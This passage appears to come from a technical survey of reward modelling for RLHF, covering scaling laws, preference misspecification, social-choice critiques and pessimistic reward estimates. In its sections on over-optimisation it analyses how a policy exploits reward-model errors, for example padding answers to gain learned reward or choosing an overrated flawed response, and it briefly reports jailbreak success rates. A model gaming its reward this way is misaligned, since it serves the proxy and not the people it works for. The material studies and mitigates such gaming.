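Large reward models improve with more comparisons, even with so many parameters that the theoretical bounds guarantee nothing. *WorldPM* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, describes models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on about 15 million preferences from public forums, or 100 to 4,800 parameters per comparison. It reports that loss on held-out data falls as a power of the amount of data and the size of the model, as in language modelling. Training on the forum data first also improved reward models that were then fine-tuned on 7,000 to 800,000 human preferences, with gains of more than 5% on many of the test tasks.

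Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much better the chosen responses become, which a lower loss does not show. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward, which they treated as the truth. This model labelled up to 300 pairs of responses for each of 1,000 prompts, and they trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the small models and scored the results with the large one. The gain in gold reward grew in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, which ranged from 600 to 300,000. This curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted much better than growth proportional to M or √M.

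Aouad and colleagues derive the curve from a simple model in which each response's gold reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest. The best a policy can do is pick the top response among those compared, and if all of them suit the prompt, its expected advantage over an average response is at most

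s · √(2 log(1 + 2M)).

This ceiling is 3.8s for 600 comparisons and 5.2s for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. The ceiling depends on the rewards being independent. In a linear model with a few features, comparisons of some responses also reveal the rewards of others, so the number of responses compared sets no such limit. The close fit is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve over this range than for the model behind it.

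### Responses that the data do not represent

The function-class bound controls the average of eᵢ² over the compared pairs, or over new pairs drawn in the same way. A network can satisfy it and still be badly wrong about rare responses. If the mean squared error is 0.01, a kind of pair that appears once in 10,000 comparisons could contribute all of it, with a squared error of 100, or an error of 10 in the reward difference. If a policy learns to produce such responses often, the average over the old pairs is not a useful measure of the error in its rewards. Well-chosen pairs can protect against this in a linear model, because the same few weights determine every reward, but a flexible network has no such link between common and rare responses.

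Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to fix the problem without collecting new labels. They refit the reward model as the policy moves, and give more weight to old comparisons that the current policy would be more likely to produce. If the reference policy π₀ generated both responses, the weight of a pair is

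π(A)π(B) / (π₀(A)π₀(B)).

The annotator's choice does not affect the weight, because the probability of that choice given the pair is the same under both policies. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the current policy gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A comparison of A with B then has a weight of 2.5, and a comparison of B with C has a weight of 0.4.

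Reweighting matters most when the network cannot represent the true reward exactly, because the weights move its unavoidable errors away from the responses that the policy now produces. Ackermann and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the reweighted fit reaches the lowest loss the network can achieve on the current policy's pairs, which the ordinary fit generally does not. However, the bound for finite data is proportional to the largest weight, which can be huge. If the policy makes every token in two 100-token responses 5% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

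In the experiments, another reward model served as the gold reward. It labelled the training pairs and judged the final responses against reference answers. Ackermann and colleagues compared their method with standard reinforcement learning, mostly using the common algorithm PPO. They trained the policy in three rounds and refitted the reward model on the same labels between rounds. These are the shares of responses that beat the reference:

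| Model and task | Standard training | With refitted reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points, and the other rows are single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

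The reweighting may account for little of this improvement. To keep the variance down, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 17,000 into 1.01. A pair's influence falls by half or more only if its original weight is below about 10^−300. They also changed the KL penalty to measure the policy's movement in each round from the end of the previous round instead of from the original model. In a separate single run on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing the penalty alone raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three.

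## What is learned when people do not choose as the model assumes?

All the guarantees so far assume that annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes. If they don't, the fitted reward still converges as data is added, but to a reward that only approximates their real choices. That reward depends on which pairs the annotators compared.

### The nearest Bradley-Terry model

For each pair of responses, let w be the share of comparisons spent on it, p the real probability that annotators choose the first response, and q the probability under a candidate reward. With unlimited data, the average training loss is

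sum over pairs of w · [−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

Since −log q = −log p + log(p/q), and likewise for 1 − q, this equals

sum over pairs of w · [H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)].

Here H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the choice, which does not depend on the reward, and KL(p ‖ q) is the KL divergence between the real and modelled choice probabilities. Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real choices in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it (Pukdee and colleagues, Theorem 5.2). If some available reward matches every p, the minimum divergence is zero, and every best fit reproduces the real probabilities on all the compared pairs.

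Pukdee and colleagues also give the exact condition for such a match. For each prompt, the probability that a comparison has y as the chosen response and y′ as the rejected one, divided by the probability of the reverse, must equal h(y)/h(y′) for some positive function h. The reward is then log h. The condition holds if the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two distributions, with h(y) equal to the probability of y under the chosen distribution divided by its probability under the rejected one.

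A developer can therefore get data that fit the log-linear model perfectly without asking anyone to compare responses, by labelling a strong language model's responses as chosen and a weak one's as rejected. If the strong model writes a response with probability 0.03 and the weak one writes it with probability 0.01, the response's reward is log 3, or about 1.1. The reward favours anything the strong model does more often than the weak one, including habits that readers dislike, so a good fit does not prove that the reward measures quality.

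In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) use the same KL form to interpret the reward as a probability distribution. Under Luce's rule, e^reward is proportional to what they call the annotator's implicit preference distribution. For responses A, B and C in the running example, its probabilities are about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.10. In a simulation with 32,768 compared pairs, a small network recovered a distribution with two peaks. A developer could use such a distribution directly as the policy, without a separate reward-optimisation stage, but only if Luce's rule holds.

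### Noise of another shape

The mildest departure from the model is an annotator who has a single reward for each response but whose errors are not Gumbel. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, study independent errors from any one log-concave distribution, meaning a distribution whose density has a concave logarithm. The normal, logistic and Gumbel distributions all qualify. The better response then wins more than half the time. If its advantage is at least ε and the variance of each error is at most V, it wins with probability at least

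1/2 + min(1/3, ε/(2√(6V))).

For the standard Gumbel variance and an advantage of 0.5, this gives 58%, while the true figure is 62%. With enough comparisons, a learner that knows only a bound on the variance can therefore rank all responses that differ by at least ε.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit also recovers the order when annotators compare all pairs equally often, each response has its own reward, and the errors are independent and share one distribution whose shape meets a mild condition. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

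The learned rewards do not preserve the sizes of the true reward differences. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, A's reward exceeds B's by one standard deviation of the error difference, and B's exceeds C's by the same amount. Annotators then choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% and A over C 98%. The log-odds are 1.67, 1.67 and 3.76, but under the Bradley-Terry model the third would have to be the sum of the first two, 3.34.

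### Choices that go in circles

The model requires only this additivity. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a reward can match the choice probabilities on a connected comparison graph if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. In the Gaussian example the sum is −0.42, a small misfit. The misfit is much larger if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. The sum is then 3 log 9, or about 6.6, and no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

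The fitted reward now depends entirely on how often annotators compared each pair. Suppose they compare A with B as often as B with C, and vary only the number of comparisons between A and C:

| Comparisons of A with C, relative to each other pair | Fitted reward of A minus that of C |
|---|---|
| None | 4.39 |
| Half as many | 0.83 |
| Equally many | 0 |
| Twice as many | −0.66 |

If nobody compares A with C, the fitted model matches the other two pairs exactly and adds their log-odds, log 9 + log 9 = 4.39, to predict that 99% of annotators would choose A over C. Only 10% would. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the fitted rewards are equal and every prediction is 50%. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not change these figures. Good connectivity limits estimation error, but it does not help here because there is no true reward to estimate.

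Cycles in the log-odds can arise even when annotators agree about quality. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal a default preference plus the product of the true reward difference and an attention factor, which is small when the difference is hard to notice. If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default preference, the fit only rescales the reward. Suppose instead that A is the best response because it avoids a subtle mistake, while B is obviously better than C. Annotators might choose A over B 52% of the time, A over C 55% and B over C 80%. The majority is right about every pair, yet with equal numbers of comparisons the fitted reward puts B above A by 0.29, because B's advantage over C is easy to see and gives B more wins overall.

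The choices alone cannot separate a small reward difference from a large one that few annotators notice. Xing also shows that the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows as the inverse square of the attention factor, so halving that factor quadruples the number of labels. Other measurements, such as response times, can help. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons, response times carried information about the size of the difference that single choices did not. Evaluators' sensitivity to differences varied sixfold in the same dataset.

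Xing finds a cyclic component in human votes from Chatbot Arena that is larger than sampling noise can explain. This rules out an exact Bradley-Terry model, but the votes could still come from a single reward with a different noise distribution, since Gaussian errors also produce non-zero cycle sums.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a test that avoids this problem, applied to choices made by language models. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Thurstone's and Luce's models both have this property, called strong stochastic transitivity. In nearly all combinations of language model and dataset, the choices violated it by more than sampling noise could explain. The result held after controls for other suspected causes, such as the order of the options.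 Developers who use language models as judges therefore cannot assume that a single reward lies behind the labels.

A more detailed representation of the responses can reveal cycles in the choices that a coarser one hides. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits the excess loss (the loss above the unavoidable entropy) into two terms. The embedding loss is the information lost when different responses have the same features. The agreement cost is the remaining gap between the choices, as represented by those features, and the closest reward.

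In its example, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each two times in three. With one binary feature, y₁ and y₃ are indistinguishable, and their win rates against y₂ average 50%. A constant reward fits these averaged preferences perfectly, so the whole loss is embedding loss. Adding a second feature distinguishes all three responses and reveals the cycle. The best reward is still constant, so the loss is the same size, but it is now agreement cost.

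The paper's experiments used synthetic data and three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers. The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. With unlimited data and no restriction on the score head, adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because the head's output need not depend on them. This intermediate minimum therefore probably reflects limited data, restrictions on the reward or imperfect training.

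### Pooling people who disagree

Most datasets mix choices from many people. Suppose 51% of annotators always choose A, which they value 0.1 more than B, while 49% always choose B, which they value 5 more than A. The fitted reward favours A by log(51/49) = 0.04, but average utility favours B by 0.49 × 5 − 0.51 × 0.1 = 2.4. If the first group had the stronger preference instead, the choices would be the same, so no method could recover average utility from these choices alone.

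Noise in each person's choices reveals something about the strength of their preferences. If everyone in the example followed their own Bradley-Terry model, annotators would choose A only 27% of the time, and the fit would favour B by 0.99, which is the right direction but less than half the average difference in utility. The fit can still favour the wrong option. If A is worth 2 more than B to 60% of people, and B is worth 4 more than A to the other 40%, average utility favours B by 0.4 but the fit favours A by 0.14. This happens because the logistic function flattens out, so the fit gives strong preferences too little weight relative to their size.

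*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley-Terry annotators does not in general follow any single Bradley-Terry model. Pooling also means that the reward can no longer be interpreted as a preference distribution. For example, if two annotators have distributions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) over three responses, both give the third response 0.10, and so does their average, but the model fitted to their pooled choices gives it 0.18.

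Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects choices but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". This includes the annotator's identity, the instructions they received and passing errors of judgement. They proved that, whatever the hidden context, a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count if it can give each response its own reward and is fitted to data in which all pairs are compared equally often. A response's Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, is the probability that it beats a response drawn at random from the list.

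The proof starts from the best fit's property that each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. Here this means that

Borda(y) = average over all responses z of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where a comparison of y with itself counts as half a win. Replace r(y) on the right with a variable t. The result is one increasing function of t, the same for every y, so a response has a higher Borda count exactly when it has a higher fitted reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to Zermelo and extend the result to responses drawn with unequal frequencies, in which case the Borda count uses those frequencies too.

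*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the result with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. A colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, so red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2. The fitted reward is 0.30 higher for red than for blue, although three of the five people rank blue first.

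Red leads only because green is drawn for comparison often enough. If green makes up less than 20% of the responses drawn, blue comes first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the number of near-copies in the data can determine which of two other answers gets the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but it requires choosing how to measure similarity.

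The Borda count tends to favour compromises. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users want long summaries, one third want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones have 1, but the Borda count ranks medium summaries first because they win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative. The same paper estimates group rewards from a Pew survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric vehicle, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The Borda count ranks the third answer first, while average reward is highest for the fourth. A modest change in how often each answer appears in comparisons changes the Borda winner.

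Disagreement can also come from the labelling instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset, in which annotators judged the helpfulness of responses in one half and their harmlessness in the other. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

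| Reward model | Labels used | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, normal, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional, categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show the proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores, either as a normal distribution or as probabilities for a fixed list of values. The cautious versions use the score that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below, which penalises answers that people rate highly on one standard and badly on the other. Without this caution, both distributional models had higher jailbreak rates than the standard one, at 30.5% and 32.1%. The method can also detect the problem.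 In the normal version, the features explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined.

### Objections from voting theory

If fitting a reward is a way of counting votes, the standard criticisms of voting rules apply to it. In the colour example, the majority's favourite loses, and people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who prefer blue falsely ranked red last, the scores would be blue 6, green 5 and red 4, and blue would win.

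A linear reward can violate even a unanimous preference, although the Borda count never does. Suppose every annotator values a point of accuracy at 1. For each extra hundred words, 60% add 2 and 40% subtract 2, and everyone always chooses the response they value more. A response then gets 60% of the choices if it is 200 words longer and equally accurate, and also if it is 100 words longer and a point less accurate. To give both pairs the same log-odds, 0.41, a linear reward must value each extra hundred words at 0.20 and each point of accuracy at −0.20. It therefore ranks the less accurate of two equally long responses higher, although every annotator prefers the more accurate one.

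In a third pair, compared just as often, the responses have equal length and differ by 0.05 points of accuracy. Everyone picks the more accurate one, but the weight on accuracy fitted to all three pairs is still −0.07. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that this can happen for a wide family of losses, even when the learner sees every annotator's choice on every pair.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies impossibility theorems by Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen proved that no rule can accept every combination of preferences, respect unanimity, and also give each of two people the final say over even one personal matter.

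How much these results matter for reward models is open to dispute. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that the two settings differ in ways that change what the theorems mean, so the requirements for a good voting rule must be adapted before they are applied to reward models. An election has a short list of candidates, whereas a reward model must score responses and prompts that no annotator has seen. It is also not obvious that maximising average utility is right. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns to omit a grant for low-income students because most users are wealthy. In this example the Borda count gives too little weight to strong preferences, but they warn that favouring the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

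Developers can also change the method, for example by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The fitted model then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. This puts Blue first, but a 51% majority counts the same as a 99% majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that a suitable reweighting of the loss can restore agreement with unanimous and majority preferences.

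A more radical option is to give up the single reward. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in majority comparisons. In the 90% cycle, it gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, and in the colour example it puts all the probability on blue. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards such a distribution through self-play. Halpern and colleagues report that, when each annotator makes one comparison, this approach achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee on average utility. The loss in average utility can still be large when annotators' choices are nearly deterministic, because the choices then carry little information about how strongly anyone feels.

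Asking the same people more questions gets around that limit. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities and compares the same two responses d times. If one response wins W times, they estimate the user's reward difference as

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W)),

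with an empty sum counting as zero. Five wins out of five give 2.28, where maximum likelihood gives infinity. Averaged over many users with a true difference of 1.10, the estimate is 1.01 with five repeats and 1.09 with ten. The bias shrinks exponentially in d, so the number of repeats needed to rank responses by average utility grows only as the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. Simply averaging estimates that are capped at the largest possible difference requires on the order of 1/gap² repeats.

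Existing data rarely contain such repeats. Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, usually about different prompts. The theory also treats a user's repeated answers as independent, which is doubtful if people remember their earlier choices.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Annotators may also respond to something other than the reward in front of them. For trajectories, reward models usually assume that people compare the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. In an environment without randomness, this shortfall, the clip's regret, is

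best total reward from the start − (reward during the clip + best total reward from the end).

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the logistic formula uses negative regret in place of reward, it predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

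Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices following the regret model determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The usual model lacks this guarantee in several settings, including when clips last a single step and when choices have no noise. They then collected human preferences in a grid-world driving task. The regret model predicted these preferences better, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that better matched people's interests.

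One grid world is limited evidence about people in general, and the regret model assumes that annotators can recognise good decisions. It also requires the best total reward from each state, which the learner has to approximate while still learning the reward. The regret and total-reward models make the same predictions when both clips start from the same state and run to the end without randomness, because the difference in regret is then the difference in total reward with its sign reversed. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions, so for chatbots the choice between the models often makes no difference.

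## How does reward error become a worse policy?

A reward model can fit the comparisons well and still produce a poor policy, because optimisation favours responses whose rewards the model overestimates. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case in which the resulting loss never shrinks, however many comparisons annotators make. They also proved that lowering each reward estimate in proportion to its uncertainty solves the problem, provided the data cover at least one good policy.

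### Two sources of regret

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy's responses and Ĵ(π) their average learned reward. The best policy, π*, maximises J, and the chosen policy, π̂, maximises Ĵ. The regret of π̂ is the true reward lost by using it instead of π*, and it splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle part is never positive, because no policy has a higher learned reward than π̂. Therefore

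regret ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is how much the reward model underrates the best policy, and the second is how much it overrates the chosen one. A constant added to all the learned rewards cancels. If the reward is linear, the right side equals Δ·(φ(π̂) − φ(π*)), where Δ is the error in the weights and φ(π) is a policy's average feature vector. Only the component of Δ along the difference between the two policies' average feature vectors therefore matters.

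In the running example, 10,000 comparisons of responses with similar lengths left a standard error of 0.2 on the length weight. Suppose the accuracy weight is exactly right, but the length weight is off by one standard error, at +0.1 instead of −0.1. If a policy maximises learned reward and can add up to 1,000 words to each response without changing its accuracy, it will add all 1,000. This raises its learned reward by 1 and lowers its true reward by 1. The best policy adds no words. Measured relative to the original responses, the learned reward is correct for the best policy and 2 too high for the chosen one, so the bound on regret is 2. The actual regret is only 1, because the middle part of the sum is −1.

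### How selection turns noise into bias

The model is about as likely to overrate the best policy as to underrate it, because the best policy does not depend on the data. The optimiser picks a policy for its high learned reward, so its choice does depend on the data. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls the error on the best policy "intrinsic uncertainty" and the error on the chosen policy "spurious correlation".

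Over many datasets like the one in the example, the model's errors average out to about zero for a policy that always adds 1,000 words. A policy that adds the words only when the learned length weight is positive does so in about 31% of datasets. In those datasets, its learned reward rises by 1.3 on average while its true reward falls by 1, so the model overestimates its reward by 2.3 on average.

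Jin and colleagues illustrate the danger with unrelated options whose rewards a learner estimates by averaging noisy ratings. Suppose one good response has a true reward of 1 and 100 ratings, while 99 poor responses have a true reward of 0 and one rating each. If the noise in each rating has standard deviation 1, the standard error is 0.1 for the good response and 1 for each poor one. The highest estimate among the poor responses averages about 2.5, so choosing the response with the highest estimate almost always selects a poor one. Subtracting three standard errors from every estimate leaves the good response at about 0.7. A poor response then wins only if its rating exceeds about 3.7, which happens for at least one of them in about 1% of datasets.

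### A case where more data does not help

Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues' paper shows that this kind of regret can persist at every sample size. It concerns four possible responses to one prompt. Two features matter, with true weights −1 and 0.1. (A third feature is zero for every response and serves only to make the weights sum to zero.)

Annotators make n comparisons, all but one of them between responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, is the only source of information about the first feature. Response 3's true reward is higher by 1, but the annotator still picks response 2 with probability σ(−1), or about 0.27. When that happens, the first feature has one win and no losses, so its estimated weight rises to the limit on the size of the weights.

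The table shows the result for n = 10,000 when the norm of the weights is capped at 2 and the second weight is estimated exactly. The last column uses the large-sample formula with the curvature of a 50-50 choice.

| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward | Learned reward minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −2.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −2.6 |
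| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The plain estimate selects response 1, which is one unit worse than response 4. The probability that the annotator makes the misleading choice does not depend on n, so the expected regret stays at about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues give a conservative lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1.

This is consistent with their guarantee for the fitted weights. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but it adds only 0.024 to the data-weighted error because one comparison in 10,000 involves it.

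Subtracting two standard errors from each estimated reward leads the method to pick response 4 instead. Nobody compared that response with anything, but its only feature appeared in nearly every pair, so the standard error of its reward is 0.02 and shrinks as n grows. The rewards of responses 1 and 2 depend on a single comparison and have a standard error of about 2 at any n. With fewer than about 1,600 comparisons, however, the lowered estimate for response 4 would be negative and the method would pick response 3, for a regret of 0.1.

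The large-sample formula is unreliable for a single comparison, so Zhu and colleagues' proof uses their finite-sample guarantee.

### The pessimistic estimate

The algorithm starts from a confidence set of weights. Let M = Σ + λI, and let ρ be the right side of the guarantee (Lemma 3.1). The set contains every θ within distance ρ of θ̂ in the norm given by M, and it includes the true weights with probability at least 1 − η.

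The algorithm scores each policy by its lowest average reward over this set. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the score is

θ̂·(φ(π) − v) − ρ·u(π), where u(π) = √((φ(π) − v)ᵀM⁻¹(φ(π) − v)),

and v is a fixed reference vector. The algorithm then returns the policy with the highest score.

Applying the regret decomposition to these scores removes the dangerous term. If the true weights are in the set, a policy's lowest reward over the set cannot exceed its true reward, so the algorithm never overrates the chosen policy. Only the underrating of the best policy remains. The estimate θ̂ can understate its reward by up to ρ·u(π*), and the penalty subtracts the same amount again, so

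regret ≤ 2ρ·u(π*).

This is Theorem 3.2, apart from the factor of 2, which the paper absorbs into the constant. The same argument works for rankings and whole trajectories, with ρ taken from the corresponding guarantee.

**Coverage.** The term u(π*) measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. In the running example, the diagonal entries of Σ are 1 for accuracy and 0.01 for length. Let v be the reference policy's average features and λ be zero. If the best policy is one point more accurate than the reference policy, u(π*) is 1. If it is also 200 words shorter, u(π*) is √(1 + 4/0.01), or about 20, and the bound on regret is about 20 times larger.

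Unlike the bound for the plain estimate, this bound does not depend on how well the data cover bad policies. The plain estimate's bound contains the error on π̂, and nobody knows which policy π̂ will be until the data arrive. A guarantee set in advance must therefore assume good coverage of every policy the optimiser might choose.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why this distinction matters for language models. They measure coverage by

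c(π) = average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the policy's own responses,

which does not require linear rewards. It equals 1 for the reference policy and 1 million for a policy that always gives a response to which the reference policy assigns a probability of one in a million. Covering every possible policy is therefore hopeless, but covering one good policy may not be. They also ask whether over-optimisation happens because the data lack information or because algorithms misuse it. Earlier theory suggests to them that algorithms may be to blame, and the four-response example supports this, since the same data lead to a good or a bad choice depending on the method.

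Choices depend only on differences in reward, so uncertainty about the absolute level should not count against a policy. Zhu and colleagues consider two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first weight. If the reference vector v is 0, the uncertainty of the first response grows without limit as λ shrinks, but if v is (1, 0), it is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

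They remark that subtracting a constant vector v does not change the resulting policy. That is true of the plain estimate, but v can change the pessimistic choice because it changes the penalty. Suppose the length weight is estimated at 0.1 per hundred words, with a standard error of 0.2, and the penalty is two standard errors. If v describes an empty response, each extra hundred words changes the score by 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the algorithm prefers the shortest response. If v has the reference policy's usual length, both adding and cutting words lower the score, so the algorithm keeps that length.

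Setting v to the reference policy's average features also ensures that, with probability at least 1 − η, the pessimistic policy is at least as good as the reference policy. This follows because the guarantee holds with any policy in place of π*, and this choice of v makes u(π₀) zero.

**Average and individual penalties.** Because φ(π) is an average over prompts, some uncertainty cancels. A policy that adds 100 words to half of its responses and cuts 100 words from the other half incurs no penalty for length. This is reasonable because an error in the length weight would raise the estimated reward of one half as much as it lowered the other's. Jin and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from each action separately. This can give a looser bound, but it lets an ordinary algorithm optimise the penalised reward. They point out that when reinforcement learning algorithms can collect new data,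 they add the same quantity as a bonus to encourage exploration.

**The lower bound.** Theorem 3.10 shows that the pessimistic estimate has the best possible dependence on d, n and coverage. Consider all problems in which u(π*) is at most U, with v = 0. For any algorithm and a large enough n, the regret in the worst of these problems is at least a constant times

U√(d/n).

The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. Response 3 is always the worst, and response 1 is either slightly better or slightly worse than response 2. Only a fraction 2/U² of the comparisons involve response 1. With U = 10 and 10,000 comparisons per prompt, that is 200, so the standard error of response 1's reward is about 0.14. Any algorithm would often choose the wrong response, because it couldn't reliably tell whether response 1 is 0.05 better or 0.05 worse than response 2.

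As with the bounds on the weights, the upper and lower bounds match when the curvature constant γ is treated as fixed. Jin and colleagues proved a similar result for sequential decisions with linear rewards and transitions, but their upper and lower bounds differ by factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

**Limits.** A valid ρ is far too large to be useful for a big model, because the confidence set has to allow for errors in every direction at once. In large samples, a 95% set extends 2.4 standard errors in any single direction with two features, and 65 with 4,096 features. A penalty as large as the second would rule out almost any change to the policy, so the theory is more useful for choosing the form of the penalty than its size.

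Pessimism also protects only against sampling error. If annotators do not choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the confidence set shrinks around the wrong reward as data accumulate, so the penalty disappears even though the error remains.

### Low average error, high regret

Even without the linear model, a small average error does not guarantee low regret. Suppose almost all of the reference policy's responses have a true reward of 1 and the reward model scores them correctly. One response in 10,000 has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 2. The root mean squared error is 0.02, but a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the flawed response, so its regret is 1. Making the flaw rarer would reduce the average error without reducing the regret.

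Under best-of-N, expected regret rises gradually with N. Here it equals the chance that at least one of the N responses is flawed, which is 0.1% for N = 10, 10% for N = 1,000 and 63% for N = 10,000.

The coverage coefficient c(π) determines how much damage such errors can do. Let ε be the root mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. Averaging the error over π's responses instead means multiplying each error by π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the result is at most ε√c(π), so

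regret ≤ ε√c(π*) + ε√c(π̂).

In the example, c(π̂) is 10,000 and the second term is 100 × 0.02 = 2, which equals the error on the flawed response. High regret therefore requires a large average error or poor coverage of one of the two policies. Limiting how far the policy can move from the reference policy keeps c(π̂) small, and pessimism removes the second term.

The first term is unavoidable. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider algorithms that can draw responses from the reference policy and see their probabilities and learned rewards. Their Proposition 2.3 shows that for any such algorithm, and any coverage level c of at least 16 that some policy reaches, there is a problem with regret of at least

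ε√c / 4.

Suppose the reference policy gives 100 responses equal probability, the model scores them all equally, and one is actually better by 1. Then ε is 0.1, and c is 100 for the policy that always gives the better response. An algorithm can't tell from the scores which response is better, so it can do no better than guess, and its expected regret is 0.99. The general lower bound for this case is 0.25.

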